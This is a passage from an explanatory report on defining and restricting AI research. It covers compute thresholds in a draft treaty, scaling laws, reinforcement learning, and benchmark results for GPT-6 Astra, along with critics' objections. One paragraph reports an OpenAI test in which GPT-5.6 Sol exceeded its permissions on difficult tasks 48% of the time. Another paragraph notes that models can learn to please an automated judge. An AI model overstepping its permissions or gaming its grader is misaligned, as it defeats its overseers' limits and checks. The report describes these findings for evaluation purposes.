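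The exemption for applications is also less clear than it looks. Machine translation is an application, so Vaswani and his colleagues might have thought the exemption covered their work. It wouldn't have, because the work turned out to advance general abilities, but they could hardly have been sure of this in 2017. Article VIII also gives "scientific discovery" as an example of an exempt application. A system that was good at scientific discovery in general would be well on the way to general AI, and AI research is itself a science. The proviso about general abilities would presumably exclude such a system, in which case researchers can't tell from the name of their field whether their work is legal.

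The drafters seem to expect such accidents. Article IX requires governments to set up secure ways to report and contain restricted discoveries that people make inadvertently.

Researchers can measure an innovation's contribution afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments suggesting that most innovations have only small effects, and that two account for 91% of the gain in efficiency at the largest scales considered. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and the second was finding a better way to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on.

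Both of these innovations helped more as models grew. The transformer's design probably explains part of this in its case. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time. The calculation for each word depended on the result for the previous one, so adding chips did not speed it up much. A transformer relates every word to every other word at once, so many chips can share the work. This matters far more in a huge training run than on a single machine.

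This makes the test hard to apply in advance. Vaswani and colleagues beat the best previous systems on two translation benchmarks, using a small fraction of the usual training computation. They also got good results on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. An unusually alert official might have noticed that hint of generality, but the experiments were small, and the design's advantages were least visible at that scale.

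### Measuring compute instead

With a compute limit, officials don't have to forecast what an idea will lead to. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23 FLOP.

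Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would take two years to reach 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025.

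The drafters would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Compute is the best substitute available, and some enacted laws also use it.

Any fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model needs C FLOP today, an equally capable one will need C/3^t FLOP after t years. The lower limit is a hundredth of the upper one, and 3^t reaches 100 when t is about 4.2. So a little over four years after the treaty took effect, somebody could train the equivalent of a banned model without telling anyone.

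It could happen sooner. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, the four years would shrink to about thirteen months. A commenter objects that the result depends on including a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match with less compute. This is a reasonable objection to using 60 as a measure of progress in the best algorithms, but a compute limit based on one of these inefficient models could still become outdated that quickly.

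DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly the compute needed for training can fall. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that it was trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, although it performed at least as well as Meta's large model Llama 3. Another tenfold reduction would have brought its training below the 10^24 limit. The article also argues that companies will spend the savings on even larger models. If so, a fixed limit that triggers monitoring rather than a ban would still catch the leading companies but miss more and more of those behind them.

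The drafters restrict research because, if they limited only compute, algorithms would keep improving and governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. For training runs between the two limits, developers could use only techniques on a list approved by officials, so inspectors would not need to predict whether a new method was important. This rule is much easier to enforce than the "materially" standard, but it treats a useless new method the same way as one as important as the transformer.

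### How much compute an idea needs

Compute limits apply to training runs, and many important ideas come from work that uses far too little compute to exceed them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, used the papers that introduced them to estimate how much compute the experiments had used and how fast the hardware was.

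He found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total compute equal to what it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer was well within both limits. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/250 of the amount at which the draft treaty's monitoring would begin, and ran on a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

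A quarter of the innovations used almost no compute in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. If a new method is certain to give the same answer, nobody needs to train a whole model to check that it still works. Some of these innovations still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, such as a method for sharing a large model's memory among many chips, which needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

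These figures leave out most failed experiments, because published papers rarely mention them, so finding the innovations took more computing power than the figures show. Barnett also could not include the secret discoveries of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and he did not study reinforcement learning or anything else that happens after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so the innovations may have required less computing power than researchers used to find them.

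Among innovations that required significant compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that, if this continues, the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, the level at which the draft treaty would ban training altogether. A compute limit that would hardly have slowed research in the past might therefore slow it more in future.

A stronger objection to the conclusion that important research needs only a few chips is that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which also cites Barnett's result, attributes this observation to experienced engineers, including Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper. A researcher with eight H100s might have twenty promising ideas and no way of telling which two are good. Finding out requires large experiments, which are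 easier to detect.

The two findings are compatible. A limit on compute would do little to stop people from having ideas, but it would make it harder to tell which ones are good. How much this would slow progress depends on how often the small experiments give misleading results, and nobody has published a good measure of that. The limit would hardly matter for the quarter of innovations that only speed up an existing calculation, because small experiments are unlikely to mislead people about those.

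If inspectors cannot tell from the amount of compute what researchers are doing, they have to look at people, documents and models instead. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of eight H100s in the world. He lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, automated review of companies' code, and permanent auditors like those the United States has at nuclear power plants. Under another measure, inspectors would judge contribution by results, looking for models more capable than the declared methods could explain, since this might mean somebody had used a forbidden idea.

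He deliberately does not say which research governments should restrict, although that is the hardest part to decide. Even an auditor with full access to a laboratory's code needs to know what to look for.

### Five cases

The four tests often disagree about the same piece of research:

| Research | Aim | Sufficiency | Contribution | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 transformer paper | No | No | Yes, but hard to tell in 2017 | No |
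| A more efficient AI chip | Usually not | No | Yes | No |
| An interpretability method | Usually not | No | Sometimes | Usually not |
| A benchmark | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| An automated research agent | Often | Possibly | Yes | Depends how it is built |

The transformer paper passes only the test of contribution, so the other three would all have missed it.

A chip design can't produce general AI by itself, and its designers may have no interest in general AI, but it makes every large training run cheaper. Fitzgerald and colleagues left chip research out because they wanted to know who was trying to build AGI. Scher and colleagues restrict it by name because they want to stop anyone from building AGI, and because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

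Interpretability is research into how a trained model produces its outputs. Most interpretability researchers want to make AI safer. A method for detecting when a model is lying might not make the model more capable, but an engineer who can see why a model loses track of long proofs may be able to train one that doesn't. Article VIII has no separate exemption for safety research, so officials would have to judge each method by its likely effects.

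A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. Some benchmarks are designed to measure general AI, such as the tests that Burnell and colleagues propose for comparing AI systems with ordinary adults. Benchmarks can also speed up its development, because developers work hard to improve their scores and can use similar problems for reinforcement learning if a program can mark the answers. Restricting benchmarks for this reason would be odd, because observers also need them to judge whether general AI is near.

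An automated research agent, a system that does AI research by itself, is the only one of the five that might be sufficient, because with enough compute it could do whatever research general AI still required. Yet a compute limit might not stop a small team from building one, because the team could write software around an existing model instead of training a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that their current framework would not be enough once a model could do much of the work of AI development. Governments would then have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them.

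The right test for the sceptic's claim that nobody is doing candidate research is whether any whole programme, including everything it can borrow from others, could be sufficient to produce general AI. For individual ideas, a better test is whether they could contribute to it. Aim and scale are useful evidence, so a company that says it wants general AI and is training enormous models deserves a closer look. But a company that does neither might still develop something general AI needs.

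### Too broad or too narrow

A definition that is too broad restricts harmless work, which is a serious problem in AI because so many people use its methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. A rule against teaching or publishing certain methods could affect a large share of these people, most of whom are not involved with frontier models.

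The drafters admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the 1946 American law on nuclear weapons, under which information about making them is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone at a private company. It is not clear that this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996, the United States also used its controls on arms exports to hold back private work on cryptography, including techniques that now protect ordinary people's bank accounts.

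Vague rules can deter more research than they prohibit. A researcher who faces prison for work that "materially" advances AI will probably avoid anything that might qualify, including some safety research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He counts this reduction as a benefit of the law, but the same fear would presumably also drive people out of neighbouring fields that the law was not meant to cover.

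If the definition is too narrow, one permitted idea as important as the transformer might undo years of limits on compute, and there could be little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than deep learning, so they leave room to restrict other kinds of research later, such as AI modelled on the brain.

How broad the definition can acceptably be depends on the size of the danger. The drafters think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify their rules, but a person who thinks the chance is one in a million has little reason to give up any academic freedom to reduce it. It also depends on what the definition is for. An analyst who mistakenly puts a harmless project on a watch list wastes a few hours of work, while a court that makes the same mistake may end somebody's career. So it makes sense to use a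 broad test of contribution when deciding what to monitor, and a much narrower test that is easier to check when deciding what to ban.

Biologists have faced a similar problem with dual-use research, which can help people but could also be used to harm them. Almost any discovery about disease fits that description, so in 2012 the United States government adopted a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". It covered research reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misuse to cause serious and widespread harm. The policy required oversight only for work that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was likely to have at least one of seven listed effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. The government has since revised these rules, but they show how to turn a vague worry into criteria that a university committee can check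 before an experiment begins.

Scientists have also drawn such lines for themselves. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. As Scher and colleagues recount, the guidelines ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

AI has no equivalent of the list of pathogens. Chip designs and methods for decentralised training come closest, because an official can usually recognise them. Algorithms are harder to recognise. A committee reviewing the transformer in 2017 would have seen a faster way to translate English into German and French, and would probably have approved it under the biologists' standard of reasonable expectation.

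## Larger models and reinforcement learning as a route to general AI

Most leading AI companies are trying to build more general systems by pretraining very large models, training them further with reinforcement learning, and letting them work for longer before they answer. OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend).

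This programme is the leading candidate for general AI by most of the tests in the previous section. Several of the companies say they want to build general AI, and their training runs are the largest in existence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that training OpenAI's Astra used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 processors would follow, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. People disagree about whether this work would be enough to produce general AI, though hardly anyone doubts that it contributes.

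The programme also appeals to investors because developers can estimate part of a larger model's gains before they pay for it.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text. (Models really predict fragments of words, but this makes no difference here.)

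In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more text and more compute. A common way to write such a scaling law is:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. Developers estimate a, b and c from smaller training runs.

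Suppose that we measure compute in multiples of a small trial run, and that a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1.7. These numbers are invented, but the curve has a realistic shape:

| Compute | Removable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.49 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 11.1% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the removable loss that remains. Halving that loss takes about a thousand times as much compute (2^(1/b) = 2^10, where b = 0.1 is the scaling exponent). Progress is therefore predictable, but each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the regularity of scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs that are informative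 about the future.

However, a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more general, partly because loss is an average. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and the model's loss on those words is 3.0. If a new model predicted all of them correctly and with certainty, its overall loss would fall by only 0.0003. A large improvement in reasoning could therefore barely change the loss, and better guesses at names and stock phrases could lower it much more.

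The scaling law also covers only text similar to the text used to measure it, and much of what people know about their jobs is not written down. Better prediction brings some general ability, but no point on the curve corresponds to general AI, so we can't use the formula to work out how much compute general AI would take. People have to test a model to find out what it can do.

### What reinforcement learning and longer answers add

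Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people wrote, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take it further, because the model learns from its own attempts. With a mathematics problem, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes, say, 64 separate attempts, each with its working.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known one.
3. If four are right, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the reasoning in those four more likely, and the reasoning in the others less likely.
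4. The process repeats over a huge number of problems.

Without being shown how to solve the problem, the model can learn to try a different method or check its work, because attempts that do so are more often right. But if all 64 attempts fail, the program gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

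Developers can also use more computation to answer a question, by having the model write out a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts and choose between them. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10% and k = 20, this is 88%. Making more attempts is only useful if something can reliably recognise a right answer, such as a program that runs the tests for a piece of software. Otherwise, the model may well choose a wrong one.

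Both methods work best where answers are easy to check. This explains much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, and one of the main objections to this line of research is based on it.

### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known tests of whether models can handle unfamiliar problems. They began with puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that a system can be very skilled without being intelligent if it has had enough practice. So the puzzles require little knowledge, and the organisers keep some of them private to stop developers from training on them.

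In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Ordinary people can therefore solve every task, though any one person might not solve them all.

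ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, attracted 1,455 teams to its 2025 contest, and the winner scored 24% at $0.20 a task. The best commercial model it had verified by the end of the contest, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% by repeatedly refining its answers. These scores show how much a model could gain from extra work on each answer, but they are a year old and no longer indicate what the best models can do.

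The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name in March 2026, made up of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games, but no frontier model scored as much as 1% at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September were much better, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two of them. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long conversations so that it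 could keep using earlier work. Both harnesses ran the same semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving the model's reasoning mattered more than how much reasoning it did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects a comparison it had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

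Which harness is fairer depends on the question being asked. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI had already objected to it in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning between moves, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but its objection is reasonable, because the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking on earlier moves.

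About 500 members of the public took part in those tests, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even when the models won.

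Astra was not cheaper than people, though. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay ARC Prize's human players for about a thousand completed games, at about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed. This matters for definitions of general AI that require machines to be cheaper than human workers, although prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly.

### Questions that most experts cannot answer

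FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds up to 98%. There is no baseline for ordinary people, and even a professional mathematician would find most of the problems outside her speciality.

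Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, covers far more subjects. Specialists in over a hundred fields wrote its 2,500 difficult questions, which are either multiple choice or short answer. The best models at first answered fewer than a tenth correctly, and Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro ten months later. Again, nobody could be an expert in all these fields, so a model can outscore every human on the exam and still be unable to do any one specialist's job.

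Together, these tests are good evidence that the programme produces broad abilities. Astra learned unfamiliar games that need almost no knowledge and solved problems that need years of study. A sceptic can no longer say, as in 2015, that AI systems are good only at the one thing their designers built them for. But these tests all consist of short, well-defined tasks with definite answers, unlike most jobs.

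That is one reason why Brockman's hint that Astra might begin the age of AGI was premature by most definitions, as was Huang's declaration a few days later that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, more carefully, calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

### Mistakes that add up

Yann LeCun has used a calculation to argue against language models for several years. Suppose a model has a probability e of making a mistake at each step, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a model would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never.

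The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are too pessimistic for current models, because a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what had happened. A system needs this kind of check to stop errors from accumulating. The check works well in a game because a wrong prediction soon becomes obvious, but a lawyer who misreads a contract may not find out for years.

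The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also worries about reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and accepts reports that it is an advance, but says the key question is how robust its new abilities are. He expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got to try the model before its launch.

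Later evidence supports him on reliability. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, but scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and questions the model declines to answer count as zero. A score of 54 could therefore mean 77% right and 23% wrong or, much better for an employer, 60% right and 6% wrong with the rest unanswered.

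A model also has to stay within its instructions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This result would be reassuring if it held elsewhere, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra later in September over safety concerns. A perfect result on one test is evidently not enough to show that the next model will be reliable.

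### Learning on the job

People usually get much better at a new job over their first year. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay the same after training, so it can learn from a task only by keeping notes or a record of the conversation. Without them, it loses what it learned from the task. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, which let it keep its reasoning. This suggests that fairly ordinary software can make up for some of the weakness. But the software only had to preserve what Astra had learned during one game. Nobody has shown that notes can replace a year of experience, in which an employee learns thousands of small things about her clients and colleagues, many of which she could not write down.

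Chollet's view of intelligence strengthens this objection. ARC Prize's definition of general AI requires learning any skill as efficiently as a person, so strong performance after enormous amounts of training is not enough. Astra used few actions per level, which is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something new quickly. But developers can train models on the public games, or on thousands of similar ones they make themselves, even if the test games are private. It is therefore hard to know how much of Astra's efficiency would carry over to a skill that is nothing like a puzzle game.

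Roitblat (2025) makes a broader version of this objection in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He argues that people choose well-structured problems, design the networks and supply the training data, which leaves the models only a relatively simple calculation. General AI would have to do much more of this work itself.

This described models better in February 2025 than it does now. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so Astra had to find the goals as well as reach them. It also invented a compact notation for recording the positions of objects and the order of its planned moves. But people still chose the games and made sure each one had a goal to find, whereas a researcher deciding what to work on next can't be sure there is one.

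### Work without an answer key

The most serious objection may be that reinforcement learning depends on rewards that can be checked. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a business strategy was wise or a friend's advice was kind. If reinforcement learning works only where such checks exist, this approach could produce systems that are superhuman at mathematics and programming but mediocre at most other work. Marcus suspects that Astra will be best in domains where answers can be verified.

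Developers can train a second model to judge the answers, but the first may then learn to give answers that the judge rates highly rather than good answers. Developers can also write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI used rubrics in a new test of everyday tasks. The company surveyed about 4,000 people, and around 100 users then wrote the tasks and rubrics. These users had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like.

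GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% overall, and Astra scored 80%. Astra scored 90.4% on planning meals for a parent with newly diagnosed diabetes and 98% on managing volunteers before a flood. These results weaken the objection, since the tasks have no single correct answer and scores rose a great deal in nine months. But the company used its own test on its own products, and a rubric makes an open-ended task more like a checkable one, because someone who knows the subject has already decided what matters, which is often the hardest part of the task.

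### Flawed and overused tests

High scores can also come from problems with the tests. The simplest problem is contamination, where the questions or answers were in the training data. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have found signs of contamination in many widely used benchmarks. They add that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release. They recommend tests that change every month or generate new questions each time. Language models largely drafted the report, and people then checked it.

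Some benchmark questions also have wrong answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Such errors can make a model look worse than it is, or better if it has memorised the wrong answers.

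These problems are a good reason to disregard small differences between models, but they are unlikely to explain the whole trend. A rise from about 5% to nearly 98% is too large for corrected errors to explain, and the large improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from games whose answers developers had not published. The greater danger is that companies improve whatever people measure, so a model could do very well on every popular test but much less well on work that nobody has made into a test.

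### Whether language models are the wrong design

LeCun's deeper objection is that language models are the wrong kind of system. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported that in September 2026 he was still saying they are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from seeing and acting in the physical world, and he wants to build systems that learn models of that world directly.

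A chapter on robots and other embodied systems in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also argues that a system cannot learn to act by passively reading text or watching video, and has to try things and see what happens. Reinforcement learning already lets language models do this in software, so the objection no longer applies to them as it did to models that were only pretrained. Astra's results suggest that what they learn can be quite general. But the games are simple and their rules never change, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same model could run a kitchen. LeCun's view will be easier to dismiss if such models become good at physical work, but general AI does not require physical work if it is defined as covering only intellectual work.

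For nearly a decade, Marcus has argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks, and in particular symbolic models of how the world works. When ARC Prize reported that Astra was writing down such models as it played, he called it extraordinarily vindicating. A supporter of scaling could reply that the result supports scaling, since the network seems to have produced the symbols without anyone building them in.

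Neither can be sure, because OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models, which suggests gradual improvement. If OpenAI had instead added a new component to handle symbols, Astra's success would be evidence that scaling alone was not enough.

Marcus still thinks Astra falls well short of AGI. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten criteria for AGI, and he thinks Astra meets one or two. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes his complaint that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". The complaint is fair, although the ten criteria are themselves only a proposal.

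### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The most quoted evidence that present methods are insufficient is the AAAI report's survey, which the Brookings article cited. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AAAI published it in March 2025.

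Brookings treated the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers who took part in the survey, which is probably wrong because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for instance, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the response rate for AGI was somewhere in between, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped the topic.

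About a fifth of participants were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and only 19% worked in corporate research, although companies develop most frontier models. Academics may be less likely to overrate the industry's methods, but they see less of its unpublished work.

The question is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" could include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the first widely used models trained heavily this way appeared only in late 2024, while the panel was working, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs.

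The panel's reasons were that current systems planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously, had no structured memory of past events, and were weak at causal reasoning and dealing with the real world, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claims about planning and causal reasoning, at least in small artificial worlds, but much weaker evidence against the claims about learning and memory. The panel also reported that most scientists did not expect a quick solution to false statements by AI systems, and so far those scientists have been right.

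Among the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Astra uses symbols but writes them itself, so it is unclear whether those respondents should count that as a symbolic technique or as evidence that developers no longer need to provide one.

### What would have to be true

For this programme to reach general AI without a new idea, at least four things would have to be true:

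- Larger models and more reinforcement learning keep producing useful gains at a price that companies can pay.
- Skills that models learn from checkable tasks carry over to work without clear answers, or rubrics and automated judges become good enough to train them on it.
- Notes, longer records and occasional retraining can replace the learning that people do on the job.
- Models make so few mistakes, or catch so many of their own, that they can work for weeks without somebody checking each step.

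The evidence is strongest for continued gains. Scaling laws have held over a very wide range of compute, and test scores were still rising quickly in late 2026. But scaling laws can stop holding, and a company that needs a thousand times more compute to halve the removable loss will eventually run out of money, electricity or fresh text. Some evidence, such as results on OpenAI's everyday tasks, suggests that skills carry over, but too little of it comes from independent tests. Models have become better at long tasks but are still far from reliable about facts.

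Much also depends on what counts as a new idea. Keeping a model's reasoning between requests is a fairly obvious piece of engineering and a much smaller advance than the invention of the transformer, but it raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Developers make many improvements of this size every year. The programme could therefore be sufficient even if today's exact methods are not, as long as it only needs more engineering of this kind. LeCun thinks it needs a much larger advance.

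We have the least evidence about how well models learn on the job, because almost all tests finish within hours. A company could test this directly and fairly simply by giving a model and a new employee the same job for six months, letting both keep any notes they liked, and comparing how much each improved.

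## Open-ended search, world models and other routes

People chose the design of today's frontier models, the procedure that trains them and most of the problems they train on. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed that a computer should find all three. An "AI-generating algorithm" would start with something simple and, through a long automatic search, produce general AI. Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory, was very unsure but thought this would probably succeed before what he calls the manual path, in which people invent the components of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to join them.

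Clune had two main reasons. First, he expected AI design to follow the same path as computer vision. Researchers spent decades trying to program vision by hand, then hand-designed only the visual features, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole task, which worked better. Second, he pointed to evolution, a very simple algorithm that eventually produced the human mind, so at least one process of this kind has worked.

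Language models are mixed evidence for Clune's view. They fit the historical pattern, because they learn from text what earlier programmers wrote as rules of grammar. But Clune thought the manual path might need dozens or hundreds of components and an effort like the Apollo programme to combine them, though he allowed that a few components might be enough. Companies have got a long way by enlarging one fairly simple design.

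### What the algorithm would have to find

An AI-generating algorithm would need to find good architectures, or layouts for neural networks. A program can generate many layouts, train a network with each one, and make variations of the best. By 2019, such a search had produced the best result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but people designed the transformer architecture.

It would also need to find good learning procedures, a process researchers call meta-learning. A network practises a new task in an inner loop, while an outer loop changes the network so that it will learn the next task faster. One method looks for starting values from which the network learns quickly with ordinary training. Another trains a network to learn through changes in its internal activity, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Clune's group used meta-learning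 to reduce forgetting in a network that learned 600 simple tasks in a row. This is relevant to the on-the-job learning that current models lack, though a job is much harder than those tasks.

Finally, the algorithm would have to generate its own environments: the tasks, the world in which a system attempts them, and the reward for success. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied part. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, but this self-play will never teach it to drive or write poetry, because the board and rules never change.

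### Inventing tasks and solving them

Clune and his colleagues had made a start with POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. It is an example of open-ended search, an algorithm that keeps generating new problems and new solutions without a fixed goal. Each problem is an obstacle course for a simulated walking robot, and each solution is a neural network that controls the robot. One cycle goes like this:

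1. POET takes a course that its paired network already handles well, copies it and changes the copy slightly, for instance by widening a gap or raising a tree stump.
2. It tests the existing networks on the new course. It throws the course away if all of them fail badly or if any of them completes it easily. Among the courses that remain, it prefers those least like earlier ones.
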